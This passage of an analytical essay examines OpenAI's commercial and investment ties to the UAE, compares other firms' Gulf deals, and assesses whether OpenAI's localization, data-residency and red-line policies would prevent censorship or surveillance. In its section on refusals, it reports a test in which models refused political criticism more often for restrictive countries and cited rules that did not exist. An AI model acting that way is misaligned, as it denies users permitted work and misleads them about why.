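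If engagement is a bet, as Kwon called it, it is also unclear what losing would look like. The UAE's Freedom House score has not changed since the partnership began, but there is little reason to expect a half-built data centre to change it. The wartime arrests over online posts are better evidence. They came about ten months after OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, and in November OpenAI signed four more agreements. Its executives may have raised the arrests in private, but there is no public sign that the arrests slowed the partnership, and OpenAI has never said what would. Until it does, almost any outcome is compatible with the bet, and outsiders cannot hold the company to it.

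### Emirati money in OpenAI

OpenAI's financial ties to Abu Dhabi are older than OpenAI for Countries, its programme for spreading democratic AI. The main Abu Dhabi investor is MGX, a technology fund whose founding partners are Mubadala and G42. CSIS notes that MGX was one of the partners in the $500 billion Stargate project when OpenAI announced it in January 2025. OpenAI for Countries followed four months later.

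The investment has grown since. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Varghese in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. In the autumn OpenAI sought up to $30 billion more in a round to be led by Emirati investors and the American firm Coatue. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) described the round as a bridge to a stock market listing. The target then fell to about $20 billion. *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, reported that a group of Emirati investors including MGX would be the largest backer, with billions of dollars, while Coatue and SoftBank discussed a few hundred million each. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that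 investors wired the first $11 billion on 6 November, four days after the Abu Dhabi signings. The sources did not name the investors.

These sums are small compared with OpenAI's needs. Deutscher cites a report that the company has more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments. Even if Emiratis supplied the whole $20 billion, it would cover about 3% of that. CNBC also reported that investors had approached OpenAI about the round in September. OpenAI could survive without Abu Dhabi's money, but it would have to find other funding quickly while preparing for a listing.

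The concentration of roles is more worrying than the amount of money. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX, one of OpenAI's large investors, and G42, its main local partner. Mubadala, which helped found MGX, is now an OpenAI customer. If OpenAI ever had to refuse a request from Emirati security officials, Tahnoon could use several of these business ties to put pressure on the company.

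None of this proves that Kwon's argument is insincere, since people often sincerely hold views that also benefit them financially. A fair test would be whether OpenAI has ever turned down Gulf money or business because of its stated principles. OpenAI has not publicly disclosed such a case.

### Microsoft, Google and the Saudi deals

OpenAI is one of many companies with deals in the Gulf. Microsoft's investment in G42 made the group a large customer for its cloud. In *Abu Dhabi's bet on AI is starting to pay off*, Tareq Alotaiba, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, reported that Microsoft had spent almost $7 billion in the UAE, more than it had pledged to either France or Germany, and had promised to train a million residents in AI by 2027. When Microsoft and G42 announced the investment, they said that a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, would ensure "responsible"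 development and use of AI. They didn't publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it would stop an Emirati agency from using Microsoft's services against a dissident. Most of the scrutiny in Washington concerned China.

Microsoft has also shown that a supplier can act against a government customer. In September 2025 it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. This is probably the best recent evidence that it's better to have an American company involved. But Microsoft acted because journalists had found sources willing to talk. In the UAE, such a source would risk a very long prison sentence, and the journalists would have to work from abroad.

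Google's Saudi project drew the most organised opposition. In 2020 Google agreed with Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, to open a cloud region (a group of data centres serving local customers) in the kingdom. In 2021 Amnesty International and 38 other groups and individuals asked Google to halt the plan until it could show how it would protect people's rights. They had reason to worry about data within the Saudi state's reach, because American prosecutors had already charged two former Twitter employees with spying on users for Saudi Arabia. Google said it had commissioned a human rights assessment and acted on the results, but it did not publish the assessment. The region opened in 2023. That year, Human Rights Watch made a similar request to Microsoft about a planned Saudi data centre.

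Amazon and xAI have attracted less attention. Amazon said in 2024 that it would invest more than $5.3 billion in a Saudi cloud region, and in 2025 it announced further plans with Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025, Elon Musk's xAI agreed with Humain to build a 500-megawatt data centre and offer its chatbot, Grok, across the kingdom. The deal closely resembles OpenAI's plan for the UAE, but it is half the size and xAI did not mention democracy when announcing it. MGX has invested in xAI too.

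### Anthropic and Gulf investment

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the most relevant comparison for OpenAI's critics because it also talks about democracy. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. He admitted that this would enrich "dictators" and give them "some soft power" over Anthropic, but thought the capital was worth it. He wanted the investors' role to be purely financial and continued to oppose building large AI training clusters in the region.

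MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and joined its $65 billion round in May. Varghese reports that it bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November. MGX put its paper gain at about $20 billion. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar's sovereign fund also took part in the May round.

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasted these investments with an Anthropic policy paper, also from May, which argued that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. Matthew Tokson, the Utah law professor, told the outlet that the Emirati stake made Anthropic's argument look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere one. The Intercept thought the stake was probably small and its influence limited. It also found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set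 up staff access to Claude. These records are weak evidence because they don't show how many people use it or for what. Anthropic declined to comment.

The table compares the deals. The fourth column covers only conditions that the companies have made public, and private contracts may contain others.

| Company | Gulf partner | What is supplied | Published rights conditions | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
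| OpenAI | G42, Abu Dhabi's government, ADNOC, Mubadala | Models, engineers and joint operation of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster; MGX invests in OpenAI | General rules on model use; none specific to the UAE | Mostly journalists and policy commentators |
| Microsoft | G42 | Cloud and AI services, $1.5 billion investment | "Responsible AI" assurances, text unpublished | Mostly Washington, over China |
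| xAI | Humain | Planned 500-megawatt data centre, Grok across Saudi Arabia | None known | Little aimed at the deal itself |
| Google | Aramco | Cloud region | Rights assessment, unpublished | Amnesty and 38 others asked for a halt |
| Amazon | Saudi government, Humain | Cloud region, AI computing | None known | Little |
| Anthropic | MGX, Qatar's sovereign fund | Shares in exchange for capital | General rules on model use; none known for investors | WIRED, The Intercept |

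Most of what OpenAI does in the Gulf is ordinary for its industry. Microsoft did business with G42 before OpenAI did, xAI has promised to provide a chatbot throughout a Gulf monarchy, and Anthropic takes money from the same fund as OpenAI. OpenAI stands out for doing so many kinds of business with one ruling family at once, and for working directly on how a government applies its rules.

OpenAI differs from other companies more in its language than in its conduct. Anthropic's rhetoric about authoritarians is harsher, but Anthropic has not described its Emirati investors as part of a democratic project. OpenAI made the UAE the first partner in a programme whose stated purpose was to spread democratic AI, so Schaake's complaint about a false label applies more to OpenAI than to any other company. Duffy's complaint about giving capable technology to a government that doesn't protect its people's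 rights applies equally to Microsoft and xAI. Critics who focus on OpenAI's slogan risk overlooking companies that never claimed to act on principle.

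## Would OpenAI's safeguards prevent censorship and surveillance?

OpenAI and its critics disagree most sharply about what the company would do if the Emirati government asked it to hide information or help watch people. Asked about censorship in October 2025, Jason Kwon told WIRED, "We might add, but we're not going to eliminate." He apparently meant that a partner government could have local material added to ChatGPT but could not have anything removed. However, a policy OpenAI published four months later allows the company to remove material.

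### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

On 6 February 2026, the day OpenAI published that policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. People familiar with the project said this version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials told Semafor that it was for the government's own use.

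The most damaging claim, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, came from one unnamed person who had worked on the project. It concerns what the UAE wanted and doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed. Other evidence is consistent with this claim but no firmer. The Preamble had earlier reported that unnamed executives on the Stargate project described customization for public bodies as leaving out "culturally or religiously sensitive" material.

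OpenAI adapts an existing model for each country by training it further, because building a new one each time would cost too much. The same technique can train a model to use Gulf Arabic or to avoid a subject, so outsiders can learn very little from the word "localized" about what has changed.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a launch since. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reported that a senior official said Abu Dhabi's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026, which was around the time of the Semafor story. The project may therefore have contributed to the agreements the two sides signed in November, but this is a guess. Civil servants could also be using a tuned model without any public launch.

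Everyone else in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI told Semafor it would adapt where Emirati law prohibits certain content. This version matters more to ordinary people than the government's does. OpenAI said in a press release, carried in Mid-East.Info's *OpenAI expands data residency to the United Arab Emirates*, that around 60% of 18-to-24-year-olds in the country use ChatGPT weekly.

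### Omissions with a notice

OpenAI says in its localization policy that localizing ChatGPT may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires it to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It also promises to identify anything it adds.

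Kwon had ruled out removing information, but the policy permits it as long as OpenAI tells the user. He may have meant only favours to governments, though he did not distinguish these from legal orders. A legal exception also appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, which bars localization from overriding the main rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". That version is dated 27 October 2025, the same month as Kwon's interview.

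A notice is much better than silent censorship, because a reader who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But Emirati law determines how much OpenAI may have to leave out, and the cybercrime law prohibits information that harms the state's reputation, which could include almost any criticism of the government. The policy also does not define what counts as a legal requirement. OpenAI might insist on a court order or accept a letter from a ministry, and the policy does not commit it to contesting either.

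### Which rules cover a government's version

OpenAI's strongest commitments are its red-line principles, which apply wherever anyone uses its models. They bar using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, acts of violence, "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or eroding participation in civic processes. They also include a general commitment to safeguard people's privacy.

The promises about objectivity and notices are narrower, covering only the products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages but does not require the same commitments from developers who build on its API (the interface through which other software uses its models) and from administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts. Its separate usage policies still apply to both groups.

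| Commitment | Public ChatGPT | Version on a government's API or organisation account |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution or mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| No manipulation or erosion of civic participation | Required | Required |
| Objective account of the facts | Required, except where the law demands otherwise | Encouraged |
| Notice when the law requires an omission | Required | Encouraged |

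OpenAI has not stated which set of rules applies to the Emirati version. If civil servants use it through a ministry's account, or if G42 builds it on the API, the weaker rules probably apply. This is an inference from the documents, but it fits what OpenAI told Semafor about the version's intended users.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity, one of the weaker rules, as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and argues that this keeps any change of viewpoint transparent. The change is transparent to a user who gives the instruction, but OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that users may never see instructions from a developer. A ministry could therefore instruct its assistant to take the government's side, and users might not know.

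OpenAI has good reasons to give developers this freedom. A company that sells debate practice needs a chatbot that will argue one side, and a bank doesn't want its assistant discussing elections. But OpenAI wrote these rules assuming that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors, and a government department has no competitors.

### One question, two chatbots

Suppose a student in Sharjah asks the public version of ChatGPT why Ahmed Mansoor is in prison. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should give a balanced answer that includes the charges and sentences, the government's claim that the mass trial concerned terrorism, and the view of human rights groups that the courts punished him for peaceful criticism. If the UAE then demanded that OpenAI remove the groups' view, and OpenAI accepted that the law required this, the student would get an answer without that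 view and a notice that something had been left out because of Emirati law.

Suppose a clerk puts the same question to an assistant that his department runs on OpenAI's models. If the department had told the model to discuss only permits, a refusal would be reasonable. But it might instead have told the model to describe Mansoor as a man convicted of terrorism and add nothing more. The documents don't settle whether OpenAI would allow that. It probably would, because explicit instructions override the objectivity default, nothing requires a notice, and one selective answer probably doesn't amount to "manipulation". The case for calling it manipulation "at scale" would be much stronger if the department gave the same answer to every pupil in the country, and OpenAI would have to decide where to draw the line.

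OpenAI's red lines apply most clearly in a third case, in which the department uploads its employees' messages and asks the model which employees sympathise with Mansoor. By answering, the model would help with persecution, which OpenAI forbids in every deployment.

### Refusals without a government order

These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but in its March 2026 post the company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can never cover every situation. Some evidence suggests that models from several companies already treat repressive governments more gently, even without localization.

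The evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a paper by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the board tested ten models from six providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it gave every model seven requests about each of four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and made each request five times. Excluding technical failures, this produced 13,524 responses.

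The models refused the two requests for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% of the time for the permissive ones. They were about equally willing to give opinions on both groups, but when they did, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. They often cited the danger to protesters, and this advice is sometimes sound.

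The UAE was not in the sample, and 34% is an average for all ten models, not a figure for OpenAI's. The board sent its requests in English from Australia and used the underlying models, not the public chatbots. It could not determine the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, an account of the project, board member Suzor suggests that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. With only five places in each group, something other than speech laws might also explain part of the gap.

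The test still gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's notices will be enough. Models sometimes justified a refusal by citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about President Trump or King Charles. OpenAI promises to tell users when the law has shaped an answer, but a model can also cite a rule that doesn't exist or refuse without giving a reason. A user in Dubai would struggle to tell whether an omission was due to the law or to the model's excessive caution. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish the government demands they receive, as some social media companies do. Outsiders could then check the notices against the published demands.

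### Who could reach people's data

Surveillance depends mainly on who can read what people type. Since late 2025, OpenAI has let business and education customers store their conversations and files inside the UAE, which it calls data residency. In August 2026 it added "inference residency", which means the model also runs on chips in the UAE. Public bodies are eligible, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. The only model available there at the time was GPT-5.2, and the Oversight Board had tested a version of it.

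According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, stored conversations and files stay in the country, and answers are generated there. Login details and billing information may go elsewhere, and some processing, such as extracting text from a PDF, may also happen elsewhere. Personal accounts are not eligible for data residency, so a Dubai resident who uses one is probably not exposed in this way, though police who seize a phone can read its chat history without OpenAI's help.

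The organisation that runs an assistant has the easiest access to its users' messages. If a ministry builds one on OpenAI's API, every message passes through the ministry's software, and the ministry can keep a copy without a warrant or OpenAI's cooperation. A resident who asks the assistant about a visa problem is sending that question to the government, even if the assistant feels like ChatGPT.

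The Emirati authorities could also demand stored data from OpenAI or its customers. Cabral explains in *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users* that data residency helps give a country legal control over data within its borders. The UAE's 2021 data protection law generally requires consent to use a person's data, but makes exceptions for legal procedures and for protecting "a public interest". A security agency could justify many demands for data under either exception.

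The ownership of the data centres also matters, and OpenAI does not identify them on its help page. If they belong to G42, employees of a group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser may have physical access to the machines. Encryption and protected hardware can make such access very hard to exploit, so an independent auditor would need to check whether it is a weakness.

EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported in 2025 that talks between the American and Emirati governments on keeping American technology from China had covered "data embassies", cloud zones exempt from local data laws. Emirati demands for data would have much less force in such a zone, but it is unclear whether the two governments agreed to create one.

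### What OpenAI could detect and stop

OpenAI appears to run its models itself, even on chips in the UAE, so it can look for abuse and cut off a customer. This is its best safeguard, and the engagement argument relies on it. If OpenAI were looking, it would probably notice a crude request, such as one to rank a list of people by their hostility to the ruling family.

A competent security agency would not have to ask openly for help with surveillance. It could have the model transcribe a call, translate it from Urdu, summarise 500 messages and match different spellings of a name, all of which a hotel chain's complaints department might also request. The text need not reveal that the messages came from a hacked phone. OpenAI acknowledged the general difficulty in its March post, writing that a model has access only to the current interaction and "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent,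 downstream use". OpenAI's staff could investigate further, but the company does not explain on its residency page whether they can read UAE customers' prompts from abroad.

If OpenAI did find something suspicious, it would still have to decide whether the activity crossed a red line. Spying on one dissident is not mass surveillance, so OpenAI would have to classify it as persecution. The Emirati government would reply that it was investigating a terrorism suspect under its own laws, and it could produce a court judgment supporting that claim. To enforce its red line, OpenAI would then have to reject the findings of a partner government's courts.

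In practice, the red lines depend on OpenAI's willingness to lose a customer, because nobody else is in a good position to enforce them. The US government could withhold chips, but it has concentrated on China. An American regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would first have to find out about the breach. People under surveillance have no contract with OpenAI and would probably never learn that a model was involved. OpenAI has announced no outside inspector for its work in Abu Dhabi.

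### Police AI and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control people concerns facial recognition, a different technology from OpenAI's. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied its use in China through records of local unrest, police purchases and software companies' products. According to ScienceBlog, they catalogued 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly three million government contracts.

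They found that police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. To test whether it worked, the economists used weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. In places whose police had already built up more AI, weather that favored protests led to less unrest than elsewhere. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, which suggests that policing made the difference rather than a place's general wealth or modernity.

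This result is more careful than the one The Preamble describes, a fall in unrest after deployment. Police agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards desk jobs, which supports Matthew Tokson's argument that automation removes people who might refuse orders. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of high unrest, a supplier had produced about 49% more software products, and such suppliers became three times as likely to begin exporting.

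The study by Beraja and colleagues shows that a government under pressure will buy AI for control and that the purchase can work, which makes it harder to dismiss the critics' fears as speculation. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their results are even weaker evidence about chatbots in Abu Dhabi, because they did not test language models and the UAE has so little open protest that a drop in unrest would be hard to measure.

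There is no publicly documented case of the UAE misusing OpenAI's models, which is mildly reassuring, but local processing began only in August 2026. If a security agency were using the models to sort intercepted messages, the public would probably learn of it only through a leak or from OpenAI.
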